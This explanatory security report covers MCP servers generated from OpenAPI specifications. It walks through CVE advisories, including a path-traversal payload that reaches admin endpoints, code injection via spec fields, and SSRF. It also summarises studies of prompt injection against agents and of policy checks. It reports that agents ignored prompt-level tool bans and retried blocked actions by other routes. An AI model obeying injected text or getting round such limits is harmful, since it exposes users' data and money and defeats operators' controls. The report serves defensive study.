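A flaw in FastMCP, the framework for building MCP servers, could let agents use operations that an organisation had left out of its tool list, if the server was generated from an OpenAPI specification. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32871* (2026) dates the advisory to 31 March 2026. CVE-2026-32871 is the flaw's number in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of known software flaws.

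### How one tool could reach the rest of an API

Many operations have a path parameter, a part of the address that changes with each call, such as the user's ID in `/users/{id}/profile`. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-338* (2026), FastMCP copied the value of this parameter straight into the address. It then passed the result to a Python function, `urljoin`, which reads `../` as a move up one level. The advisory's example combines an address template with a malicious value:

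```text
template       /api/v1/users/{id}/profile
value of id    ../../../admin/delete-all?
combined       /api/v1/users/../../../admin/delete-all?/profile
resolved       /admin/delete-all?/profile
```

The three `../` sequences cancel out `users`, `v1` and `api`. The question mark turns the leftover `/profile` into a query string, which the program at the new address ignores. FastMCP then attaches the credential it uses for every request. A tool for reading user profiles therefore calls an administrative function that is not in the specification. This is a form of server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes a server send requests that the attacker could not send directly.

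The attacker has to control the parameter's value. Anyone who can connect to the MCP server can send a tool call with any value. An attacker without that access could use prompt injection to get a model to supply the value. The advisory's script doesn't test prompt injection, because it calls FastMCP's address-building function directly and adds the administrator's token itself.

OSV lists the FastMCP vulnerability with a severity score of 10.0, the maximum, under two versions of CVSS, the standard scoring system. MITRE's *FastMCP OpenAPI Provider has an SSRF & Path Traversal Vulnerability* (2026), the official record, also includes a score of 8.5 from the software company Red Hat, which assumed that the attacker would need some existing access and that the attack would be harder to carry out. The higher score fits a server that accepts calls from anyone on the network, and the lower score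 fits one that requires a login.

FastMCP's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.2.0. The advisory's suggested fix is to URL-encode each value before inserting it, which replaces characters that have a special meaning in an address with codes. A slash becomes `%2F` and a question mark becomes `%3F`, so the malicious value becomes `..%2F..%2F..%2Fadmin%2Fdelete-all%3F`. This text contains no `../` for `urljoin` to resolve, so it is handled as a single user ID, which probably doesn't exist.

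The suggested code leaves a small gap because Python's encoding function does not change dots, so a value that is just `..` would still move the address up one level. Version 3.2.0 may handle that case separately. A server can also close the gap by rejecting any ID that is not in the expected format, such as digits only.

The flaw matters most to organisations that rely on a short tool list for safety. Suppose the team behind the imaginary invoice API removes `delete_customer` but keeps a tool for deleting draft invoices at `/drafts/{id}`. On a vulnerable server, a call to delete the draft `../customers/42` would delete customer 42. The flaw lets an attacker change the address but not the HTTP method, so a tool that sends GET requests could reach only other GET operations. Those could still expose private data, and some badly designed APIs, including the one in the advisory, make changes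 in response to GET requests.

Removing `delete_customer` hid the operation from the model, but the server's key still allowed it. The request would have failed even on a vulnerable version if the key had lacked permission to delete customers.

### Three ways a specification can carry an attack

In the FastMCP case, the malicious text arrived in a tool call. An attacker can also put such text in the specification, either by publishing a file for an API that developers want to use or by altering one on a site they trust. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) notes that developers routinely fetch specifications from other companies, public registries and community repositories, and recommends treating these files as untrusted input. The harm depends on what the generator does with the malicious text.

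| Use of the text | Possible harm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Copied into source code | The attacker's code runs on a developer's machine or a server | Escape the text, and review the generated code before running it |
| Used as an address | The server reads internal data or sends its key to the attacker | Block outside references, and set the API's address by hand |
| Shown to the model | The agent sends data or money to the wrong place | Review descriptions, and have the server check sensitive values |

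### Code injected through a specification

Orval generates API clients and MCP servers in TypeScript or JavaScript. It copied each operation's `summary` from the specification into the server's source code as a string, without escaping special characters. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22785* (2026) gives an example specification for a pet shop in which one summary starts normally and continues with a quotation mark, a command that opens the Mac calculator, and two slashes. The quotation mark ends the string early, so the command becomes part of the program, and the slashes turn the rest of the line into a comment. An attacker could use any other command instead. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8.

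He and colleagues describe the attacker's code as running while Orval generates the server. The pet shop example suggests that it would instead run later, when someone starts the server, because Orval writes the command into the server's source. If so, a developer has a chance to find the command before it runs.

Orval's developers fixed this flaw in version 7.18.0, but the program had similar ones. Eight days after its first advisory, GitLab published another, *CVE-2026-23947* (2026), about a field that describes a parameter's permitted values. Orval handled that field in separate code that the earlier fix had not touched. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25141* (2026), the next fix was also incomplete, because it dealt with quotation marks but still let an attacker inject code by other means. He et al. advise users to install Orval 8.0.2 or later, but MITRE's record lists every version from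 8.0.0 up to but not including 8.2.0 as affected, so 8.2.0 is a safer minimum.

Other generators have had the same problem with different fields. *CVE-2026-54662*, from the security company SecureLayer7, describes how swagger-typescript-api pasted the specification's server address into the code of a TypeScript client. GitLab's *GHSA-rjwr-m7qx-3fjr* (2026) describes a flaw in oapi-codegen, which generates Go code. It put a server's description into a one-line comment, so a line break in the description ended the comment and Go treated whatever followed as code.

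A generator can prevent these attacks by escaping text for the place where it will appear. A quotation mark can end a string but is harmless in a comment, while a line break can end a one-line comment. Orval's three advisories show how easily developers can miss a case. Generators that build tools in memory, as FastMCP does, avoid this risk because they don't write the specification's text into source code.

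Anyone who uses a generator that writes code can review the output themselves. The maintainers of oapi-codegen recommend keeping generated code in source control and reviewing every change before running it. They point out that the flaw in their generator causes harm only if a reviewer misses the injected code. GitLab's severity rating for the flaw lists no impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability, although the same kind of mistake in Orval scored 9.8. The difference seems to come largely from whether the raters expected anyone to read the code.

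### Addresses that the server contacts

A `$ref` field in a specification can point to another part of the same file, a web address, or a file on the local disk. The library mcp-from-openapi followed all of these references without restriction. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39885* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.5.

Corgea's *mcp-from-openapi is Vulnerable to SSRF via $ref Dereferencing in Untrusted OpenAPI Specifications* gives two examples of malicious references. One points to `169.254.169.254`, an internal address from which a program on Amazon's cloud can obtain the machine's temporary credentials. The other points to `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists the accounts on a Linux machine. The library fetches the contents while it loads the specification, before an agent has called any tool, so a host that asks the user to approve each tool call would not prevent the attack.

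The demonstration proved that the library sends the request, but not that an attacker receives the response. The library puts whatever it fetches into its own copy of the specification, so an attacker trying to steal credentials this way would still need to see that copy, perhaps by connecting to the server and reading its tool definitions.

Corgea suggests that the library either allow references only to approved hosts, or refuse all outside references and require a specification to contain every definition it uses. The stricter rule is easier to check, but any specification split across several files would first have to be combined. Users can avoid the flaw by installing version 2.3.0, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-39885* (2026).

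An attacker who changed the API's address in the specification could collect the API key the next time an agent used a tool. An organisation can prevent this by entering the API's address in the server's settings and ignoring the one in the specification.

### Descriptions and parameters that the model uses

*MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) tested what can happen when developers get a tool's description or parameters wrong. It identified six common mistakes, three of which can easily occur in generated tools.

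One flaw is using a tool's description to enforce policy. If a server relies on the model to follow a description such as "always send a copy to the audit channel", an attacker who can edit the description can change where the data goes. For a generated tool, that attacker could be anyone who can edit the specification.

The second mistake is to accept free-form text for a sensitive parameter, such as an email recipient, a web address or a cryptocurrency wallet. An OpenAPI specification often declares such a parameter simply as a string, and the generator copies the declaration. The third mistake is to let the server act on whatever value the model supplies, without its own check. The FastMCP attack depended on both mistakes, because the server accepted an ID containing slashes and never checked it.

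Hao and Tan built MCP servers for handling email, documents and cryptocurrency, and deliberately included mistakes of this kind. Their attacks on agents that used these servers relied on poisoned tool descriptions, malicious servers, and images that contained instructions. They counted an attack as successful only if the record of tool calls, rather than the agent's own account, showed that it had caused a leak or an unauthorised action.

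Across 2,579 completed runs, 31.9% of the attacks succeeded. Images worked best, at 38.7%, followed by malicious servers at 34.5% and poisoned descriptions at 22.6%. The experiment used four OpenAI models that are well behind the current ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano. The rates could be quite different for a newer model, and the servers were not generated from specifications. The experiment is better evidence of which mistakes make attacks possible than of how often attacks would succeed today.

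The researchers then corrected the servers. They removed policies from the descriptions, added lists of permitted destinations, made the servers check sensitive values, and logged every call with its arguments. This took an average of 27 lines of code per server. In smaller tests, the attack success rate fell from 33.3% to zero for email and from 75% to 50% for cryptocurrency, but rose from 8.3% to 25% for documents. If each version of the document server had 36 runs, successful attacks rose from 3 to 9, which could be due to chance.

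A separate test shows the effect of a server's own checks more clearly. The agent was supposed to post a message, and an image attachment named a channel controlled by the attacker. With the original server, the agent posted to that channel in all five runs. With the corrected server, it still posted a message every time, but never to the attacker's channel.

Reviewing descriptions is still worthwhile because a server can't check every choice a model makes. It can reject an unknown recipient, but it may not be able to detect that a misleading description led the model to pick the wrong customer from a permitted list.

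### When the specification changes

A generator can read a specification once and keep that copy, or fetch it again while the server is running. FrontMCP, another framework for MCP servers, can fetch it again on a timer. Its developers had protected the initial download against addresses that lead into an internal network, but GitLab's *GHSA-8q49-2h5h-434x* (2026) explains that the repeated downloads used a different function without this protection.

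An attacker could exploit the flaw without changing the address in the settings. Whoever controls a hostname can change its DNS record, so the name could point to a public machine when the server starts and to an internal one an hour later. The flaw affected only servers that had repeated downloads turned on and used a specification address that an attacker could influence. It has a severity score of 5.9, and version 1.5.6 fixed it in July 2026.

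Even a safely downloaded specification can contain unsafe content. A new version might change the descriptions the model reads, change the API address or add operations. If the server applies the new version automatically, as Microsoft's App Service does by default, agents can receive these changes without anyone reviewing them.

Freezing the specification prevents this, much as a lock file keeps dependencies from changing. The frozen copy has to include the contents of any outside references, or the generator will fetch their current versions whenever it loads the file. But if the API's provider renames a parameter or moves an operation, the tools may stop working until someone updates the copy. Freezing also doesn't stop the provider from changing what an existing operation does without changing the specification.

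An organisation can get most of the benefits of both approaches by downloading new versions automatically but holding them for review. The reviewer needs to read only the changes, paying particular attention to new operations, server addresses, descriptions and parameters that have become less restricted.

Hao and Tan propose a structured record that lists each tool's description and parameters, which parameters are sensitive, and what checks the server makes. Comparing the records from before and after an update would reveal, for example, that a recipient field had lost its list of permitted values.

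The records are less useful for judging a server on its own. In a test of 24 cases, half of which contained a mistake, the researchers' automatic checker found all 12 mistakes but also raised 9 false alarms. It scored 0.727 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A checker that flagged all 24 cases would have scored 0.667.

### How many flaws are known, and whether anyone has used them

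He and colleagues assembled a dataset that roughly indicates how often published MCP flaws involve tool generation. They searched the CVE catalogue for records from January 2025 to February 2026 that mentioned "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol", and found 119. Removing duplicates and invalid entries left 108. They then excluded 72 in which MCP meant something else, 8 that mentioned the protocol only in passing, and 4 that were incomplete or unconfirmed.

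The remaining 24 records include 7 cases of command injection, 5 of path traversal (using `../` to leave a permitted folder or address) and 4 of remote code execution. He et al. attribute 18 of the 24 flaws at least partly to software that did not properly check its input.

At least one of the 24 does not belong there. The entry that the researchers could classify only as "Other" is a bug in a Linux audio driver with "mcp" in its name, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-68205 Detail*. Two reviewers had tested the filter on a sample of 30 excluded records, which could reveal flaws that were wrongly left out but not wrongly included records like this one.

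Only two of the 23 entries left after excluding the audio driver (about 9%) concern generation from specifications, and both are Orval flaws. This share is weak evidence of how risky generators are, because the dataset ends before the 2026 advisories for FastMCP, mcp-from-openapi and FrontMCP. A search for "MCP" can also miss flaws in programs that generate ordinary API clients. For instance, the dataset omits Orval's third flaw, although MITRE's record of it dates from January 2026.

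The number of advisories also depends on how many people look for flaws and report them. A popular generator with several advisories may be safer than an obscure one that nobody has examined, especially if the popular one's developers fix problems quickly.

An advisory shows that a flaw exists, and a severity score estimates how much damage it could do, but neither shows whether anyone has used the flaw in an attack. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, adds a separate label for this to many CVE records. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-22785* (2026) shows that CISA found no exploitation of the first Orval flaw in January. For FastMCP and mcp-from-openapi, the label is "poc", meaning a public proof of concept existed. CISA assigned the FastMCP label about an hour after the record was published, so the label doesn't rule out later attacks.

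An organisation that ran an unpatched FastMCP server may be able to tell from its logs whether anyone tried the attack. He and colleagues recommend that MCP servers log every tool call with its full arguments and raise an alert when a path contains `../`. Such a log would show any attempts and the addresses the attacker tried to reach. Without the arguments, it might record only an ordinary call to a tool for reading user profiles.

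## Limiting what a third-party agent or generated tool may do

The FastMCP flaw, CVE-2026-32871, let a caller reach operations a team had left off its tool list, but only if the server's key allowed them. Restricting a credential's scope, the actions a service accepts with it, can therefore stop misuse that a short tool list does not prevent. Organisations can place limits at five points between the model and the effects of its actions.

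| Where the limit sits | Who enforces it | Whether a deceived model can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The MCP server, or a proxy in front of it | It can't use a missing tool if the server refuses the call, but it can misuse the tools that remain |
| Policy check on each call | A program between the model and the API | Only with calls that the rules allow, or by reaching the API another way |
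| Credential's scope | The service that accepts the credential | Only if it finds a more powerful credential |
| Sandbox and network access | The operating system or container software | Only through permitted files, addresses and tools, unless the sandbox has a flaw |
| User's approval | The host asks, and a person decides | Yes, if the person approves a harmful request |

The table omits instructions to the model because nothing enforces them. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested models that were given an explicit list of permitted tools and prohibited from using any others, but the models did not reliably comply. The paper then added a proxy that hid forbidden tools from each agent and refused any call to them, which by design reduced unauthorised calls to zero. The proxy does not protect against malicious text in the description of a permitted tool.

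Choosing a more capable model may not help. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models, each with 500 attacks on two agent designs. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded against agents that decided each step as they went, and 79.05% against agents that planned first. The more capable models tended to do worse because they were better at following complex instructions, including the attacker's. At least one of the four, DeepSeek-V3, is well behind current models, so current rates may differ.

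### The invoice API, one limit at a time

Suppose an agent answers customers' emails using the imaginary invoice API. It has tools to list, read and refund invoices and to delete customers, and a single API key permits all four actions. Anyone can email the agent, so an attacker can send it a prompt injection.

The team first removes `delete_customer` in the generator's settings, so the model can't pick that tool by mistake when a user asks it to tidy up duplicate records. The server must also refuse calls to the tool, because an email could still get the model to call it by name. Refunds are still unlimited, and the API key still permits deletion. If the agent can run commands on the machine that holds the server's `.env` file, a deceived model can read the key there and send the delete request itself.

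Next, the team limits refunds to $100 each. If the refund operation takes only an invoice's ID and refunds the whole amount, the call doesn't contain the sum, so the policy check has to look it up. A rule that also limits the daily total might look like this:

```python
def allow_refund(invoice_id):
    invoice = read_invoice(invoice_id)  # from the API, not the model
    return (invoice.total <= 100
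            and refunded_today() + invoice.total <= 500)
```

Without the daily limit, an attacker could get the agent to refund every small invoice. With 400 paid invoices averaging $60, the loss could reach $24,000 without any refund exceeding $100. The rule above limits the loss to $500 a day if the program handles one refund at a time. Two refunds handled at once could both be approved before either was added to the day's total. The rule doesn't check whether a customer deserves a refund that falls within the limits.

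With a read-only key, the API itself would reject refunds and deletions, including requests sent through a flaw like the one in FastMCP. Because this would also block legitimate refunds, the team could run a second server for those, with a key that can issue refunds but not delete customers.

If the API's provider does not offer restricted keys, the team can keep the full key on a proxy that forwards only permitted requests. This is weaker than a restricted key because anyone who steals the full key can bypass the proxy. Either way, the agent can still read invoices and repeat their contents in a reply to the attacker.

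Requiring a person to approve each refund could catch the undeserved $60. The approval prompt should show the customer, the amount and the reason, because `refund_invoice` and an ID alone give the person little information for judging the refund. People who see many such prompts may start approving them out of habit. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists this problem, called consent fatigue, among 38 threats to systems that use MCP.

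The host's prompt also has no effect on a program that connects to the MCP server without using that host. The team could avoid this weakness by having the tool create a pending refund that an employee releases in the accounting software. A deceived model could not release the money without the employee's login.

If the agent runs in a sandbox, such as a container that has no copy of the `.env` file and can connect only to the MCP server, it can't steal the key or send invoices directly to an outside address. It can still leak invoices through a permitted email tool. The sandbox also can't reverse a refund, which takes place on the API provider's machines. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) similarly argues that network isolation gives limited protection once an agent can carry data between several MCP servers.

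### Why tight limits are hard to write

HTTP methods are a poor basis for access rules because a refund is a POST request, as are many harmless updates. Tool annotations can describe consequences better, but they only inform the host. If a publisher labelled a refund tool as read-only, a host might skip its confirmation prompt, and the API would still issue the refund. With a read-only credential, the API would reject the request regardless of the label.

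A service's permission scopes also may not match an agent's task. For example, a single scope for changing invoices might cover both correcting an address and issuing a refund, so an agent that only needs to correct addresses could also issue refunds. Errico and colleagues observe that MCP tools often have more authority than their work requires. A policy check can make finer distinctions because it can read a call's arguments, but someone has to write and maintain its rules.

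Those rules are easy to write for a number and much harder for free text. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) describes a document-processing server with a tool that would fetch any web address a caller gave it, including the internal one where programs on Amazon's cloud obtain credentials. The developer fixed this by allowing only approved domains, which works because the tool needs only a few sites. No such list exists for the body of an email, which may contain a customer's bank details either because the user meant to send them or because an attacker wanted them.

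A sequence of tool calls may be harmful even when each call is acceptable on its own. Errico and colleagues give the example of a support ticket that asks the agent to collect logs from the company's data warehouse and upload them to an outside address "for analysis". Reading tickets, querying the warehouse and uploading files could all be part of the agent's normal work. To stop the leak, a policy check would need a record, when the agent tries to upload the data, that it came from the warehouse.

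A call can also be wrong only because of when it happens. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a guard that checks each call against a policy and the steps before it. The guard stopped 411 calls for bad timing, mostly because the agent had not yet authenticated the customer or read the record it was about to change. It can also refuse an action that the user has approved, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket.

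A list of permitted tools blocks any that an MCP server adds later, but someone has to review the additions. Agents may also retry a blocked operation in a different way, as Errico and colleagues warn. For example, an agent that can't use a refund tool might issue a credit note instead, if it has a tool for that.

### Controlled tests of policy checks

Several research teams have tested whether policy checks stop attacks without preventing useful work. *Progent* (2025) reports that the checks in its system, also called Progent, reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left the agent about as useful as before. Progent's rules can consider a call's arguments, so they can allow an email to a colleague and block one to a stranger.

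The same tests included a defence that removed whole tools. It stopped fewer attacks than checking arguments did, and it made the agent less useful, because it had to block every use of a tool or none. This suggests that an organisation that can adopt only one of the two should check arguments rather than shorten the tool list, at least for tools that the agent needs.

*NOMOS* (2026) tested rules that a program had compiled from written policies. It used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while some of the data it reads contains an attacker's instructions. Without the rules, attacks in the banking tasks succeeded 46.5% of the time against a Gemma model and 44.1% against a Llama model. With the rules, the benchmark recorded no successful attacks on either. In the travel tasks, harmful calls got through the rules in 0.7% of cases for Gemma and 1.4% for Llama. The written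 policy did not forbid one of the two Llama calls, an email that sent the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named.

AgentDojo's score did not capture all of the harm. In the banking tasks, attackers still diverted payments to people the user already paid, which the rules allowed. In nine cases with the Llama model, the agent carried out deletions that an attacker had ordered.

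The score also exaggerated the harm in the Slack tasks, where it counted 10.5% of attacks on the Llama model as successful although no harmful call had run. Some of AgentDojo's attacks aim only to change what the agent writes, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The benchmark's percentages are therefore good evidence that policy checks block most known attacks, but a poor guide to the exact share of harm that remains.

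*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) measured usefulness as the share of requests for which the agent made the correct tool call. With no attack, OpenAI's 120-billion-parameter open-weight model made the correct call for 99% of requests. Malicious text lowered that share by diverting the agent from its task. A policy check restored some of the lost usefulness because the model read the refusal message and adjusted its next call. A clear refusal can help an agent return to its task, but it could also help a deceived agent find a way around the rule.

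These tests all concern policy checks, so they don't measure how much useful work an agent loses when a sandbox restricts its access to files and the network. That loss could be large for skills, since CertiK expected many OpenClaw users to leave sandboxing off.

### Permissions and authentication in practice

Of the 87 official MCP servers that relied entirely on a REST API, Mastouri and colleagues found that 64 (73.6%) always offered all their tools, with no setting to shorten the list. The other 23, which let users turn tools off, were generally larger, with a median of 35 tools compared with 16. The developers of most servers had already omitted much of the API. Some hosts also let users disable tools, so users of the 64 servers may still have had some control over the list.

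Only nine of the 87 servers (10.3%) used OAuth 2.0, while 42 (48.3%) used an API key. With OAuth, a user approves specific scopes for one application and can later withdraw that approval without affecting others. Providers can also offer restricted API keys, so a server without OAuth does not necessarily have excessive access. The sample dates from July 2025, and practice may have changed since.

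In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet and audited 414, of which 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Across the 640 servers, he also counted 687 tools whose names or descriptions indicated that they could run shell commands without a login. Anyone who found a server with such a tool could potentially take over its host machine without attacking a model.

The 91.8% figure is not the share of all internet-facing servers that lack OAuth, because Padilla's method excluded many of those most likely to have it. He left out servers that answered his first request with an authentication error, and he says he tested only servers that required no authentication. Some of the servers without OAuth may have had other protection, since he found API keys and fixed tokens in use. He reports the number of servers with tools that anyone could call for only one scan, in which it was 106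 of 464, or 23%.

Padilla attributes the lack of OAuth partly to the protocol's history. Its designers first expected servers to run on the user's own machine, where the operating system separates one user's programs from another's. They added remote connections later and left authentication optional. Padilla wants the development kits to require OAuth for remote servers unless a developer turns it off.

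Adding OAuth would not be enough if developers implement it badly. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. The researchers confirmed the flaws existed but did not take over any real accounts, and they tested complete attacks only in their own environment. The result shows that mistakes are very common, but not that an attacker could break into all 119 servers.

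### An audit of what a server can do

To decide what to forbid, an organisation first needs to know what a server is capable of. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, built a program for this called mcp-sec-audit. It has two methods:

1. It searches Python code and tool descriptions for patterns that indicate a capability, such as running commands, writing files or contacting the network.
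2. It runs the server in a Docker container and sends the tools malicious arguments, such as shell commands and file paths containing `../`. A monitor in the Linux kernel records the commands, file access and network connections that result.

The program then calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 and recommends restrictions. For a server that reads files, for example, it recommends giving the container access only to the folders it needs, preferably read-only. The recommendations are generic, and someone still has to turn them into working settings.

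Huang and colleagues tested mcp-sec-audit on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Its code search flagged only the two written in Python, because it can't yet analyse JavaScript, which the other seven use. The tool flagged all nine when it ran them.

The perfect score is less convincing because five of the JavaScript servers received the same risk score, 60.7, although their flaws ranged from prompt injection to outdated packages and a misleading name. An outdated package may do nothing unusual in a test, so the program could have been reacting to something that most JavaScript servers do when they start. A test on harmless servers would show whether it was, but the researchers report no such test and give no false-alarm rate.

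They also ran the program on MCPTox, a benchmark of 491 tool-poisoning samples based on 45 real servers. The program detected 367 of the samples, or 74.7%. The paper also reports a 100% detection rate, but only for samples that contained one of the indicators the program looks for.

The program rated 92.3% of the poisoned samples as low risk and the rest as medium, even when it detected the poisoning. Huang and colleagues suggest that developers automatically reject any server whose risk is rated critical, but no server or sample in their tests received that rating, so this rule would not have rejected any of them.

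The program's list of capabilities is probably more useful than its score. If the list shows that an invoice server can run shell commands, a reviewer can ask why it would need to. The program identifies only what a server can do, so it can't determine whether the server's job requires that capability.

### Agents that run on their sellers' machines

A customer can't sandbox an agent that runs on its seller's computers, and normally can't insert a policy check between the agent's model and its tools. The main limit on such an agent is the access the customer grants it. When a seller uses OAuth, its agent sends the user to the login page of the service it needs to access, which lists the scopes the agent is requesting. If the user agrees, the service gives the seller an access token, and the agent attaches it to its requests. The seller often also receives a refresh token, which it can use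 to get new access tokens when the user is no longer present.

The agent can reach whatever the token allows, whether or not its current task requires it. Some services let the customer restrict the token to particular resources, such as one code repository. Where that isn't possible, the customer can create a separate account with few rights and connect the agent to that account instead of an employee's. If the customer runs the API, the customer can also route the agent through a proxy it controls and check each call there.

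These limits apply only at the connected service. Errico and colleagues mention a bug in the MCP server of Asana, a project-management company, that exposed data across customers' accounts. A narrow grant would reduce the data such a bug could expose but would not prevent the bug. *Prompts Don't Protect* identifies another gap that its proxy does not cover. An agent with few permissions may pass a task to one with more, and a customer may not know that the seller's agent does this.

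To revoke access, the customer should withdraw the grant in the connected service's settings, because cancelling the seller's subscription may leave the token valid. The seller then can't use the refresh token to get new access tokens, but some services still accept an existing access token until it expires. An API key that the customer pasted into the seller's website is separate from the OAuth grant, so the customer has to cancel the key as well. If each seller has its own key, the customer can cancel one without interrupting other software.

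Revoking an agent's token doesn't recover data the seller has already copied or undo what the agent did. Any other key, email-forwarding rule or user account the agent created may keep working after the original token stops. The customer needs the service's own activity log to find these, since the seller's record could be incomplete.

### The dispute over local server commands

When a server runs on the user's own machine, the host starts it by running a command from its settings and connects to it through standard input and output (STDIO). OX Security, which sells software security products, considers this a serious vulnerability in MCP, but Anthropic, which created the protocol, does not.

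According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, OX began with GPT Researcher, a program that lets users add a STDIO server by entering a command. The host machine ran any command entered there, even one that did not start an MCP server. OX traced this behaviour to the protocol's official development kits, which many other programs use.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms and obtained ten CVE numbers for flaws in individual products. OX argues that tens of thousands of developers can't all be expected to find and fix the same problem. It wants Anthropic to change the development kits so that they run only commands on an approved list, or only servers described in a manifest.

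Anthropic told OX that it does "not consider this a valid security vulnerability" because changing the settings file requires the user's explicit permission. It also says developers are responsible for checking any input they pass to the launcher, and has since advised caution with STDIO connections. Similarly, the Model Context Protocol project does not treat attacks between a host and the local server it starts as vulnerabilities in the protocol, because the two may run with the same privileges.

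The security company ARMO accepts that OX's findings are real but objects to singling out MCP, since many other programs on a developer's machine also run commands from configuration files. Cantina's *mcp stdio code execution risk*, however, notes that the MCP project's own guidance treats local server setup as a risk of arbitrary code execution and calls for explicit consent, transparency and sandboxing.

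Anthropic's argument is convincing for someone who edits the settings on their own computer, because that person could run the same command anyway. It is less convincing for GPT Researcher, where a stranger may be entering a command that runs on someone else's computer. GPT Researcher's developers could prevent this by refusing commands from users, whether or not Anthropic changed its kits.

The argument also depends on the host asking for permission. OX Security reports that in Windsurf, a coding tool, a prompt injection could run a command without any action by the user, while GitHub Copilot displayed an explicit warning. Users therefore have the choice that Anthropic describes in some products but not in others.

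OX's proposed list of approved commands would help, but probably less than the company claims. Its own table of flaws includes one in Upsonic, a product that already had such a list. An attacker could bypass that list through the arguments to `npx` or `npm`, programs that many people use to start legitimate MCP servers. A list that permits `npx` must also restrict which packages `npx` may run.

OX's largest figures, 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances, are measures of how widely the affected software may have spread, not counts of confirmed attacks. OX has added detection of the problem to the products it sells.

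### The dispute over "always allow"

OX also tested what happens after a user tells a host to stop asking for approval. It connected a malicious MCP server to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Haiku 3.5, a small and now old model. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the server first requested a harmless file, and the user chose "always allow". The server then requested sensitive files, including `.env`, and received them without another approval prompt.

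OX presents this as a failure of human approval, because the user had seen only a harmless request. According to OX, Anthropic replied that "always allow" had worked as documented, and that a model's ability to detect malicious content is a best-effort measure, not a security boundary.

The two companies disagree about how much a user accepts with one click. Anthropic's interpretation follows the documentation, and asking about every file would soon cause consent fatigue. But a user who approves access to one harmless file may not realise that the permission also covers passwords and keys. A host could limit the permission to a single folder and still ask about files like `.env`. A newer model might refuse the second request more often than Haiku 3.5 did, but Anthropic's own reply is a good reason not to depend on that.

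The invoice team would face the same choice with `refund_invoice`. If an employee approved one deserved refund of $60 and selected "always allow", the agent could issue later refunds without asking. The policy check would still enforce the $500 daily limit, so the team could lose at most $500 a day through these refunds.
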